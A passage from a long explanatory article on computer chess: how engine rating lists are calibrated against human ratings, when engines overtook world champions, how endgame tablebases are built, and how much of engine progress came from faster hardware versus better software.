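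It is unclear whether the Swedish list's ratings were cut enough in 2000. In 2003 Shredder 7.04 reached 2810 and became the first program above 2800 on the list, according to ChessBase's *the first chess program to break 2800*. The same year, in ChessBase's *Computers vs computers and humans*, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas used results against people to estimate that Shredder, Fritz and a third program were at 2700 to 2720. This suggests the list was still about 100 points too high. But Sonas also found that the strongest programs scored less than expected when they were favoured by more than 100 points, and more than expected against players above 2600, so an estimate based on weak opponents would be too low. Kasparov drew two matches against programs that year, which suggests they were above 2800, but the two matches totalled only ten games.

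### How an error in the anchor spreads

CCRL set the level of its ratings to match those of SSDF, the Swedish rating list. It chose 14 engines that were also on the SSDF list of 24 November 2006 and made their average rating equal to their SSDF average. Adam Hair, a CCRL member, explained this method in 2012 in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*.

Suppose the 14 engines averaged 2700 on the Swedish list but would have averaged 2600 in tournaments against people. A new engine that scores 76 per cent against them is 200 points stronger, so it enters the CCRL list at 2900 instead of 2800. A later engine that scores 76 per cent against that one enters at 3100 instead of 3000. Every engine on the list is rated 100 points too high, including those written after 2006.

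Only games against people could expose this error in the level of the ratings, because the gaps between the engines are correct. More games between engines would reduce random errors but would not reveal this one. SSDF first rated the Mephisto Polgar computer at 2057, with a margin of 57 points, after 94 games. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973, with a margin of 17.

The people who run the lists have sometimes shifted all the ratings for other reasons. In 2012 CCRL took 100 points off every engine's rating, and Graham Banks explained that its ratings had been well above those on other lists. Hair said the change had nothing to do with statistical accuracy. Another group, CEGT, took 200 points off its ratings at about the same time, so the gap between the two lists grew from about 50 points to 150. Hair asked whether CCRL should stop comparing engines with people and set the leading engine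 to zero. Others objected that chess players know roughly what 2000 or 3000 means and would find negative ratings baffling.

In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a thread begun by nimh, Kai Laskos gave a rule of thumb that corrects for the stretching of the CCRL scale as well as its level. The two scales meet at 2800, and each CCRL point above that is worth 0.7 of a FIDE point. Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3600 would then be about 3360 on the human scale. Laskos suspected that the true factor for the newest engines was 0.4 to 0.5, which gives 3120 to 3200. Without games against people, there is no good way to choose between these figures.

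The human scale has also changed. In March 2024, FIDE adopted a proposal from Sonas to raise all ratings between 1000 and 2000, by almost 400 points at the bottom of that range and almost nothing at the top. The beginner's rating of 800 used for the start of the climb is on the older scale.

### Draws and the rating ceiling

Draws shrink the rating gaps between the best engines, and how much depends on the starting position. John Kominek, replying to De Billoëz, compared two groups of engines about 160 points apart, using 324 starting arrangements of the pieces. The measured gap ranged from about 80 to 240 points, depending on the arrangement. The normal starting position was the third worst of the 324 at separating the groups.

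The effect also depends on the method of calculation. CCRL uses the program Bayeselo, which makes its own assumptions about how often engines draw. In a reply to Vanthoor (2024) in *CCRL rating list*, Larry Kaufman described it as roughly counting each draw twice, which compresses the ratings of engines that mostly draw. In January 2024 CCRL stopped using the program's default draw rate and had it estimate the rate from the games. Many weaker engines fell by about 120 points and Stockfish gained roughly 50, although the engines themselves had not changed.

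Regan takes the effect of draws further and argues that it puts a ceiling on chess ratings. Imagine an engine so good that it can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. Its opponent can win all the other games but still drops half a point in each draw, so the opponent's score cannot exceed 1 − d/2. By the Elo formula, the largest lead the opponent can earn by playing this engine is

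x = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

| Share of games the engine can always draw | Opponent's best possible score | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 920 |
| 10% | 95% | 512 |
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |

If an engine rated 3600 could always draw half its games, no opponent could earn a rating above 3791 by playing it. Regan adds that the engine may need to choose slightly weaker moves at random, because if it always played the same move in the same position, it might lose every game to an opponent that had worked out a win in advance. He thought the ceiling on ratings might be close in chess but higher in Go, where each side makes more than a hundred moves and a tiny difference can decide the game.

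Today's engines seem to reach a limit when they play themselves, though nobody knows what share of games they could draw against perfect play. Kominek first ran a tournament between several versions of Stockfish, searching up to about 262,000 positions a move. Beyond that, each version played only copies of itself with larger or smaller search limits, up to 537 million positions a move. Stockfish 10 and 11, which had handwritten evaluation functions, passed a rating of 4000 and were still rising. Versions 12 to 15.1, which use neural networks, levelled off at about 3600. Kominek found that the newer versions could always draw a certain percentage of the games, so searching more positions stopped widening the gap between copies.

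The older versions were not really 400 points stronger. Kominek expected Stockfish 15.1 to beat Stockfish 10 easily if both searched the same number of positions. Stockfish 10 had gained its extra points from weaker copies of itself, which kept making mistakes it could exploit. Ratings can be badly wrong even within one pool if some players are only loosely connected to the rest.

### Rating the moves instead of the results

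Because people and engines play so few games against each other, some researchers have compared the quality of their moves. In the late 1970s Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec devised a test of 24 positions, half of them tactical and half about strategy, mainly the handling of pawns. They gave it to people and programs. People's scores ranged from 2 to 21 and rose with their ratings, so they could use a program's score to estimate its rating on the human scale without any games. Belle's score gave an estimate of 2150, slightly below its later official rating.

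Matej Guid and Bratko applied the idea to whole games. They had Hyatt's program Crafty search 12 ply on every move after the twelfth in all the world championship matches. They measured each champion's accuracy by how much worse, on average, Crafty rated the moves played than the moves it ranked best. An obvious objection to the method was that Crafty was weaker than the champions, and they later repeated the work with stronger engines.

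Regan's intrinsic performance ratings convert such comparisons into Elo points. He had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate essentially every legal move in thousands of games by people rated from 1600 to 2700. He used these evaluations to model how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each move, based on how much worse it is than the best one. To rate a new set of games, he fits the model to the moves played and finds the matching human rating. He leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead, and he allows for the larger errors that people make when one side already has a clear advantage.

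| Match | Computer's score | Computer's intrinsic rating | Kasparov's intrinsic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1996 | 2 out of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 3½ out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

Deep Blue's 1997 figure is close to Hsu's performance rating of 2875 for the same match, and Regan reached it without using the results or Kasparov's official rating. Regan's figure is no more precise, however, because its margin of two standard errors is about 200 points, the same as for a rating difference based on six games. Kasparov's 2585 was 230 points below his official rating, which fits his own later view that he had played badly. The 265-point gap between him and Deep Blue is still within the combined margin of error.

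Intrinsic ratings can differ widely from results, as they did in 1996. Deep Blue's 305-point lead in intrinsic rating should have given it about five points out of six, but it scored two. Regan warns that his method measures accuracy better than it measures how difficult a player makes the game for the opponent. Kasparov won by steering the machine into positions it handled poorly, and he could do that without playing the moves Rybka ranked highest.

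The method also depends on which engine judges the moves. Regan thinks that with Rybka 3 as the judge, the method probably stops distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100. When nimh used the accuracy of moves to compare the FIDE and CCRL scales, the result put the best engines less than 150 FIDE points below perfect play. Laskos found this odd, and nimh's explanation was that the judging engine was too weak to detect the mistakes of players better than itself.

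Intrinsic ratings work better for tracing the long climb than for judging single matches. Regan's figures are 2120 for Chess 4.7 in 1978 and 2180 for Belle at the 1983 US Open. Both are not far from the programs' official ratings, although the margins of error are 490 and 300 points. He concluded that the early estimates of computer strength were basically right.

### When computers passed the best players

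The date of the crossing depends on what counts as passing the best human. The table gives the number of years to each possible date from 1957, for which Hans Moravec gives an unsourced rating of 800, and from 1967, when Mac Hack received the first rating based on tournament play.

| Test | Date | Years from 1957 | Years from 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match win over a world champion | 1997 | 40 | 30 |
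| SSDF rating above the best human rating | 2006 | 49 | 39 |
| Consistent superiority in matches | 2005–06 | 48–49 | 38–39 |

Deep Blue's win is the easiest milestone to put a date on, but six games were too few to show which player was stronger. AI Impacts therefore used ratings. In 2006 Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list, above Kasparov's record of 2851 and the 2882 that Carlsen reached later. Counting from 1957, AI Impacts concluded that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman.

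In 2006, Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's record of 2851, but SSDF's last correction had lowered its list by 100 points. Without that correction, the crossing would have come at least three years earlier. ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) gives the leading program's rating in January 2003 as 2755, which would have been 2855 on the uncorrected list. If the list was still 100 points too high in 2006, Rybka's rating should have been 2802, and it had not yet passed Kasparov's record.

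Match results avoid the calibration problem because they do not depend on a rating list. Kasparov could still draw with the best programs in 2003. Between June 2005 and December 2006, Hydra decisively beat Michael Adams, computers won the second Bilbao event, and Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning champion. These results make 2005–06 the best-supported date for the crossing and suggest that the Swedish list was roughly accurate by then.

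The climb averages about 43 points a year whether it is measured from 1967 or from ten years earlier. Mac Hack's first rating, in 1967, was 1239, well above a beginner's level, and Rybka's 2902 came 39 years later. The earlier start gives a rise from 800 to 2902 in 49 years. Both calculations mix different rating scales, and Mac Hack's 1239 was based on only five games.

Training with chess programs probably helped raise the human record that computers had to beat. As evidence that players learn from machines, AI Impacts notes that Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero. Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, more than three years before DeepMind announced AlphaZero, so only earlier engines could have helped him get there. Bobby Fischer peaked at 2785 in 1972, when programs were still too weak to teach a champion anything. If Fischer's rating is the benchmark instead of Kasparov's, the crossing on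 the Swedish list came in 2003, when Shredder reached 2810.

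## Endgame tables and perfect play

Nobody knows how far the best engines are from perfect play in a full game, but programmers have worked out the exact results for positions with few pieces. An endgame table lists every position with a given small set of pieces, including the kings, and records whether each is a win, a draw or a loss.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works back. King and queen against a lone king is one of the smallest examples. Suppose White has the queen:

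1. The program lists all the positions. Without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, so the program needs only 10 squares for Black's king instead of 64. With up to 60 squares for White's king and 62 for the queen, there are at most 37,200 arrangements, each with White or Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate. In one of them, White has a king on c6 and a queen on b7, and Black's king is on b8.
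3. It marks every position in which White can move into a checkmate. One such move is enough. With the queen on h7 instead of b7, White can play it to b7, so this position is a win in one move.
4. It marks every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a win for White. Suppose Black's king is on c8, with White's pieces still on c6 and h7. Black can only move to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7.
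5. It repeats the last two steps, working back from the newly marked positions. If White's king is on c5 and it is White's turn, moving the king to c6 reaches the position just marked, so White mates in two.
6. It stops when a round marks nothing new. The longest win takes ten moves. All the unmarked positions are draws, mostly because of stalemate or because Black can take the queen.

This is minimax with exact results in place of estimates. Step 4 takes more work than step 3 because the program must check every reply. Ronald de Man, who designed the most widely used tables, outlines a two-stage method in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Ajedrecista, 2026). The program first collects the positions from which Black could move into a known loss, then discards any where Black has a move that avoids losing.

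In endings with more pieces, a capture leads to a smaller ending and a promotion leads to a different one, so the program needs the tables for those endings first.

### Distance and the fifty-move rule

A player who knew only which positions were won could move from one to another forever without making progress. Most tables therefore also store a distance, which the winner tries to shorten and the loser to lengthen. There are three common measures:

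- Depth to mate is the number of moves to checkmate.
- Depth to conversion is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win.
- Depth to zeroing is the number of moves to checkmate, or to a capture or pawn move that keeps the win.

The best move can depend on whether the table measures depth to conversion or depth to mate. Suppose White can take a rook and mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and mate on the second. Taking the rook is best by depth to conversion, but ignoring it is best by depth to mate.

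The third measure exists because of the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. A player following the shortest path to mate may run into this limit when a slower path with an earlier pawn move would have avoided it. Some otherwise winning positions cannot be won under the rule, so they count as draws in practice. The result can also depend on how many of the fifty moves the players have already used.

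In 1988 FIDE extended the 50-move limit to 75 moves for six kinds of ending, because tables had shown that some wins needed more than 50. It withdrew the exceptions in 1992.

### From four pieces to seven

Stiller's *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (1996) credits retrograde analysis by computer to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who described it in 1965. In the 1970s Ken Thompson computed a table of queen against rook for his machine Belle. Players had believed that the rook must stay near its king, because the queen could otherwise attack both at once and win the rook. The table showed that the rook could often leave safely and harass White, the side with the queen, from the side of the board. Regan gives the longest defence as 31 moves before White captures the rook, or 35 before mate.

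Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this ending against Belle. On his first attempt, Browne conceded after 45 moves that he could not win within the 50-move limit, according to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*. He studied the ending at length and tried again in 1978. This time he captured the rook on move 50, the last allowed, after repeatedly putting Belle in zugzwang over the final 16 moves. Perfect play would have saved him at least 19 moves.

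Thompson's five-piece tables, published in 1986, overturned long-standing theory. Authors since 1634 had considered queen against two bishops a general draw, but Thompson found wins taking up to 71 moves. Two bishops against a knight also turned out to be a general win, although an 1851 book had recommended a defensive set-up that was supposed to hold. The tables did confirm Alfred Crosskill's 1864 claim that rook and bishop against rook could take more than fifty moves to win.

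Stiller extended the work to six pieces on a parallel computer, with up to 7.7 billion positions in memory at once. In one position with rook and knight against two knights, White needs 243 moves to win a piece and 262 to mate. With rook and bishop against two knights, the stronger side wins about 95 per cent of the positions, though winning a piece can take 223 moves. The Latvian player Friedrich Amelung had argued in the 1900s that this ending was hopeless for the defender, but the former world champion Max Euwe rejected that view in 1940.

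| Pieces | Legal positions | Complete tables | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | Nalimov | 7 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | Nalimov, 2005 | 1.2 TB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | Syzygy, 2013 | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | Lomonosov, 2012 | 140 TB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | Syzygy, 2018 | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | None | 1.5–2 PB (estimate) |

The first seven-piece set is named after Moscow State University's Lomonosov supercomputer, which computed it over six months, according to *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014). Regan cites a forced mate in 545 moves from these tables, and ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports one in 549 moves. The tables have been offline since a ransomware attack in 2021.

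De Man's Syzygy tables are much smaller, partly because they store the distance to a capture or pawn move rather than to checkmate. Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece set in 2018 on machines with 1.5 terabytes of memory. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced it as the first free set of its size.

### Eight pieces in 2026

Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables that the site put online after working with the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky. The set covers positions with at least one pair of opposing pawns on the same file, such as a white pawn on g4 and a black one on g6. Neither pawn can promote until a capture occurs, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position already covered by existing tables. The program can therefore skip the many eight-piece endings that would arise if those pawns promoted.

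The set contains only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in real games, because the starting position has eight pairs of opposing pawns and at least one pair often survives. It fills 63 tebibytes, which the collaborators sent from the United States to Europe on three hard drives. It includes a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that only a bishop move into the corner would have drawn, and the table confirms this.

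Bourzutschky has also examined the eight-piece endings without pawns. The longest win he found takes 584 moves to reach mate or a won seven-piece ending, though people had expected wins of more than 1,000 moves. The seven-piece record on a similar measure is 517.

A full set of eight-piece tables is years away. In May 2026 de Man, posting as syzygy, released a program that can build them on an ordinary computer with large disks (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He had finished two of the 2,520 tables, one with six knights against a lone king and one with four knights against two rooks. The second took under six hours, but he estimated 12.5 days for the largest tables without pawns and about a month for the largest with one pawn. If all 868 tables without pawns took 12.5 days each, one computer would need about 30 years to build them, though many computers could share the work. De Man did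 not expect a full set before the end of 2030, and he thought finding someone to store two petabytes was a bigger problem than the computation.

### Can people understand perfect play?

The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through Stiller's long wins and wrote that a grandmaster understood the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. According to Regan, people consider many of the six-piece wins too subtle for a human to carry out.

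Limited memory does not explain this. Nobody memorises the tens of thousands of positions with king and queen against king, yet beginners learn a simple method that wins them all. They use the queen to drive the enemy king to the edge, bring up their own king and avoid stalemate. An ending is understandable in this sense if it has a method short enough to learn and quick enough to use at the board.

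The simplest endings can clearly be won by following a set of rules. In about 1915 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres-Quevedo exhibited a machine that played king and rook against king this way. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) explains how to prove that such rules always work. A program first marks the positions in which the rules give mate at once. It then repeatedly marks positions in which the prescribed move leaves Black at least one legal reply and every reply leads to a position already marked. The rules are correct if the program eventually marks every starting position. They need not find the fastest win, so a player can understand an ending without matching the table move for move.

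Browne's second game against Belle shows that study can also help with a harder ending. He still played far from perfectly, but he had learned enough to win against the best defence. For five-piece endings, however, Stiller cites 1987 work by Donald Michie and Ivan Bratko, which found the newly discovered winning procedures quite difficult for people to understand. Still, people could learn something from the tables, since the grandmaster John Nunn later wrote several books based on them.

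Programs can also look for rules in a table. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016) applies this to a Chinese board game in which players try to get a piece into the opponent's den. The researchers computed a table for up to four pieces and used it to build decision trees, which predict the result from a series of questions, such as which side has a piece closer to the enemy den and whether anything can stop that piece. The trees take up less space than the table, and a player could follow them. This works because a few familiar ideas predict much of the result. The longest chess wins may not follow from such ideas, or nobody may have found the ideas yet.

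The rules of chess, together with the steps of retrograde analysis, are a short and exact description of perfect play. Regan points out that the rules fit on a postcard, although the seven-piece tables they determine fill 140 terabytes. A person could in principle work out every move from this description, but would need to do a supercomputer's worth of calculation before playing the first one. People have no description of the 243-move win that is both short and quick to use. The tables do not prove that no such description exists, so the most we can conclude is that these wins are beyond present human understanding.

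### What the tables add to an engine

Deep Blue used five-piece tables and some six-piece ones, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). An engine can look up positions during its search, so it can steer towards a won ending many moves before reaching it. Even so, the gain in strength is small. *Useful data*, a copy of the Stockfish project's test results, gives the gain from six-piece tables in very fast games:

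| Stockfish version | Rating gain |
|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 14.5 to 16.5 |
| 12 to 14 | 7 to 11 |
| 15 | 2.7 |

The gain from tablebases fell when Stockfish 12 introduced the neural network. For version 17.1, Uski (2025), in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, quotes a gain of 1.3 points from the project's wiki, measured over 50,000 games with a margin of error of 1.5. A reply in the thread suggested that the test's one-sided openings might have affected the result.

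Stockfish 18's main network takes up 125 mebibytes, about a thousandth of the space of the six-piece tables. An engine that combines search with a network of this kind now gets nearly the same results without the tables as with them. The network and search therefore provide most of what the tables contribute in real games, in much less space, though not in a form that a person can read. Wins that take hundreds of moves are too rare to affect this comparison much.

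Endgame tables mattered far more in checkers than in chess. The University of Alberta's *Endgame Databases* calls them pivotal to the success of the university's checkers program, Chinook, which often reached stored positions during its searches.

### Why chess remains unsolved

Checkers has been solved, and perfect play from its starting position leads to a draw. This is called a weak solution because it doesn't cover every other position. A strong solution would, as endgame tables do for positions with only a few pieces.

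A strong solution of chess would need an impossibly large table. The seven-piece Syzygy set uses about a third of a bit per position. At that rate, storing the 10^43 positions that Shannon estimated are possible with all 32 pieces on the board would take about 4 × 10^41 bytes, more than 10^28 times the size of the seven-piece set. Positions with fewer pieces would add to this.

A weak solution needs only one good move per turn for the side whose result it is proving, so it could ignore most positions. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering examines roughly the square root of the number of positions in a full search. If a weak solution achieved a similar saving on Shannon's figure, it would still need about 3 × 10^21 positions. At one byte each, they would take up more than a million times the space of the unfinished eight-piece set. The saving also depends on trying the right moves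 first, and those moves are not known in advance.

A shortcut to perfect play seems unlikely, though nobody has ruled one out. Regan describes proofs that positions on larger boards can encode very hard computing problems. With a generalised fifty-move rule, chess on an N × N board is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of N. Without the rule, any general method must take exponential time. These results describe how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so they do not strictly apply to the ordinary 8 × 8 game.

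Nearly everyone expects perfect play from the starting position to end in a draw. The high share of draws between top engines fits this view but does not prove it, because both engines could be missing the same win.

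## Faster computers or better programs

Since programs can't play perfectly, their strength depends on how many positions they can examine and how well they use them. Faster computers let them examine more positions, and better programming gets more out of each one. Several people have estimated how much of the rise in ratings came from faster computers. Their answers range from about a third to almost nine-tenths, partly because they measured different things.

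### What rating histories can show

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings and computing power of 31 programs, from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo in 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher, or 73 points per doubling. Differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 per cent for everything else, including better algorithms.

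The 88 per cent does not measure hardware's share of the progress, because programs improved along with the computers, as in Moravec's chart, and a regression on computing power alone attributes both gains to computing power. If programmers had doubled the efficiency of their programs every time the hardware doubled in speed, computing power would account for all the variation, even though faster hardware had supplied only half the improvement. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing engineers' experiments in which more computing gave better results. Those experiments show that speed helps, but not that it produced all 242 points.

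In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013), then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for cases where she could use rating lists to separate the effects of hardware and software. Rybka 4.1 was rated just over 200 points above Rybka 1.1 on equivalent hardware, so better software alone could add a good deal. For hardware, she used the Swedish list's switch in 2008 to a computer with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. After allowing for the cores and the operating system, she attributed between 0 and 30 points to the doubled speed. Programmers on chess forums usually estimate that doubling the speed adds about 60 points.

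Deep Rybka 3 took over the top of the Swedish list in 2008, at the same time as the new computer arrived, so that year's best program doesn't help separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better software. Grace concluded that the evidence was very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress, which had averaged around 50 points a year over four decades.

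### Old and new programs on the same machine

Robert Hyatt ran a more direct test with Crafty, the program he developed after Cray Blitz. The test grew out of a dispute on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. In 2008, CRoberson pointed out in *Hardware vs Software* that Rybka 1.0 beta had a rating of 2775 on a 450 MHz processor. Hyatt replied that hardware had still contributed more than software over the previous 20 years.

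Two years later, *Final results*, a post by Hyatt under the name bob, compared Crafty 10.18, from 1995, with Crafty 23.4, the strongest version in 2010. Both versions had the same hardware, opponents, starting positions and time controls. Each played two runs of 30,000 games, and the newer version rated 360 points higher.

To estimate the hardware gain, Hyatt gave the 1995 version half its normal thinking time, which lowered its rating by 76 points, and then a quarter, which lowered it by another 88. He rounded this to 80 points per doubling. In 1995 Crafty had searched 20,000 positions a second on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a six-core Intel i7, the same version searched 30 million a second, equivalent to about 22.5 million after allowing for the work that parallel processors waste. That is a little over 1,000 times as fast, or ten doublings, which implies a gain of about 800 points from hardware.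 Hyatt trusted neither this figure nor the 360 points for software, but he was fairly confident that their ratio, about two to one in favour of hardware, would hold.

The 800-point estimate is based on two measured doublings of speed and eight assumed ones. It may be too low, because the loss grew as the program slowed down, and most of the slowdown needed to match the 1995 Pentium was beyond the slowest speed Hyatt tested.

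A more serious objection is that Crafty had fallen behind. Two versions finished third and fourth at the 1996 microcomputer championship, but by 2010 Hyatt estimated that it was 200 to 300 points behind Rybka. The forum user rbarreira argued that this gap should be counted as part of the software gain, since the question was about chess programs in general. Adding it raises the software gain to between 560 and 660 points and reduces hardware's share of the total from 69 per cent to between 55 and 59 per cent. Hyatt agreed that hardware would then have only a small edge, but warned that another program might also gain more from a modern machine than Crafty did.

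In a comparison of later programs, better software accounted for more of the improvement than faster hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke, who writes about AI progress on the forum LessWrong, compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, released about eight years later. Good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast in that time. Running Stockfish 3 eight times as fast raised its rating by 189 points, but it had to run 32 times as fast to match Stockfish 13.

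Faster hardware accounts for 33 per cent of the combined gain from hardware and software if the gap between the versions is 379 points, as on the CCRL list, and 23 per cent if it is 631, as in Stockfish's tests against itself. Both gaps come from games at equal speed, so they measure software alone, and the 189 points from hardware must be added to get the total. Hippke instead divided the 189 points by each gap and credited computing with 30 to 50 per cent of the progress. Counting doublings of speed gives hardware a similar share, 38 per cent, because hardware supplied three doublings and software the equivalent of five. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, so the shares could differ at tournament speed.

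Better software can still make a chess program much stronger on equally fast hardware. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a match between two versions of Leela with networks of almost the same size (191 million and 195 million parameters). The version with the newer design was more than 100 points stronger at all three time controls. The comparison doesn't count the computing used to train the networks.

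### New programs on slow machines

In 2014 two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claimed that all the progress of the previous ten years had come from faster computers. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, tested the claim by running Komodo, that year's leading engine, on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a quad-core desktop. Komodo took about 50 times as long to reach a depth of 20 ply on the phone as on the desktop, but it still won 5–1, with four wins and two draws.

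Silver had to enter the moves by hand, so he played only six games. If Komodo had lost one of the games it drew, its lead would have fallen from 280 points to 191. Some readers also doubted that a program from 2006 could make full use of a 2014 processor. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the players' claim. If a doubling of speed was worth 50 to 60 points to Shredder, its faster hardware was worth about 300, so Komodo would have been nearly 600 points stronger on equal machines. CCRL's list rated Komodo 8 about 500 points above Shredder 9.

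Hippke had earlier taken the same idea much further in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). Stockfish 8 played matches against slower and slower versions of itself, and against older engines to calibrate the ratings. Hippke then used old benchmarks to match each search speed to a processor and a year. Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor introduced in 1994. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish 8 and the programs of the time was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

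Hippke simulated a 486 by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish could search, but he left its memory unchanged, although a machine from 1994 would have had far less. He thought his estimates of computing power were probably within 20 per cent and certainly within 50. The link between engine and human ratings is less precise, but this matters less here than usual because, at this speed, Stockfish 8 gained or lost well over 100 points each time its speed doubled or halved. A 100-point error in the scale would therefore change the answer by less than one doubling.

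In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing test of new engines on old hardware and old engines on new hardware. In response, Hippke tried Rebel 6, a program rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so Hippke could say only that the gap was enormous.

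Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion. A team with modern programs could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing. A team with modern hardware could have won it for well under a thousandth of the cost. The software gain amounts to between five and six doublings and the hardware gain to at least ten, which is close to Hyatt's two-to-one ratio.

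| Comparison | Period | Software gain | Hardware gain | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty 10.18 and 23.4 | 1995–2010 | 360 points | 800 points | 69% |
| The same, adjusted for Rybka's lead | 1995–2010 | 560–660 points | 800 points | 55–59% |
| Fritz and Stockfish 8, at Fritz's 1995 level | 1995 to about 2020 | 50-fold | over 1,000-fold | at least 64% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, by CCRL's ratings | 2013–21 | 379 points | 189 points | 33% |
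| Stockfish 3 and 13, by speed | 2013–21 | 32-fold | 8-fold | 38% |

(The shares in the rows that give speeds count doublings.)

Some of the difference between the rows is real. Crafty's hardware doubled in speed about every 18 months, while the processors in the Stockfish comparison took more than two and a half years to double. Stockfish also began public testing in 2013, so software improved quickly just as hardware gains were slowing.

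### Why the two cannot be separated cleanly

The answer also depends on the level of play. Christiano pointed out that his comparison would come out very differently at the strength programs had reached by 2015. The programs of 1995 could hardly have reached that strength on any machine, so software would look far more important. Conversely, Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage shrank at the speed of late-1980s computers, where no program can do much. Hyatt, writing as bob in *old crafty vs new crafty on new hardware*, had similarly suspected that the 1995 version of Crafty would be less far behind the new one if both ran on a 1995 Pentium.

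The arithmetic of search explains part of this. A program that examines N positions with an effective branching factor of b reaches a depth of about

log N / log b

ply. The computer determines N and the program determines b, so their effects multiply. Take an old program with a branching factor of 6, a new one with a factor of 2, and two machines, one of them a thousand times as fast as the other:

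| | Old machine, 1 million positions a move | New machine, 1 billion positions a move |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 7.7 ply | 11.6 ply |
| New program | 19.9 ply | 29.9 ply |

The total gain is 22 ply. If the machine improves first, it adds 4 ply and the program adds 18, so the machine accounts for 17 per cent of the gain. If the program improves first, it adds 12 ply and the machine adds 10, so the machine accounts for 45 per cent. Neither order is the correct one. These depths do not convert directly into ratings, because an extra ply adds less to the new program's strength than to the old one's.

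Doubling computing power helps weak programs most. Near its full speed on a modern computer, Stockfish 8 lost only about 30 rating points when Hippke halved its speed. At the slowest speeds he tried, it lost about 300 with each halving. The measured effect of hardware will therefore be larger in a study that begins in the 1990s than in one that begins in 2013.

Programmers also write for the computers they have, so when a new machine makes a new kind of program worth writing, the gain comes from both the hardware and the software. The Northwestern program stored the board as 64-bit patterns in the 1970s, but this method became much more efficient once processors could handle 64 bits at a time. Regan credits those processors with settling the choice in favour of the method. A contributor to *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 forum thread, noted that early chess computers lacked the memory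 for some techniques, whatever their speed, and argued that neural networks would have mattered little without graphics processors.

### When the champion could have fallen

Hippke estimates that a desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him. Larger machines could probably have done it several years earlier. A later program running on the 1986 Cray supercomputer at only a fifth of Cray Blitz's speed would have examined as many positions a second as Pocket Fritz 4, the phone program that played at about Deep Blue's level. By this rough calculation, a computer could have beaten the world champion in the mid-1980s, about ten years before Deep Blue did. The Cray had far less memory than a modern computer, and its design might not have suited a modern program, so the date could be off by several years.

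Even a neural network might have played at a superhuman level on a computer from the mid-1990s. Hippke estimated that Leela would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, although it needed twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to play at that level. Nobody could have trained the network on the computers of that time.

Developing handwritten programs also required fast computers. At 30 seconds a game, one modern computer would need 17 days to play the 48,000 games it takes to measure a typical small improvement. On a machine a thousand times slower, games with the same amount of search would take more than eight hours each, and the test would take about 45 years. Stockfish's developers test over 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores, according to *Chessformer*.

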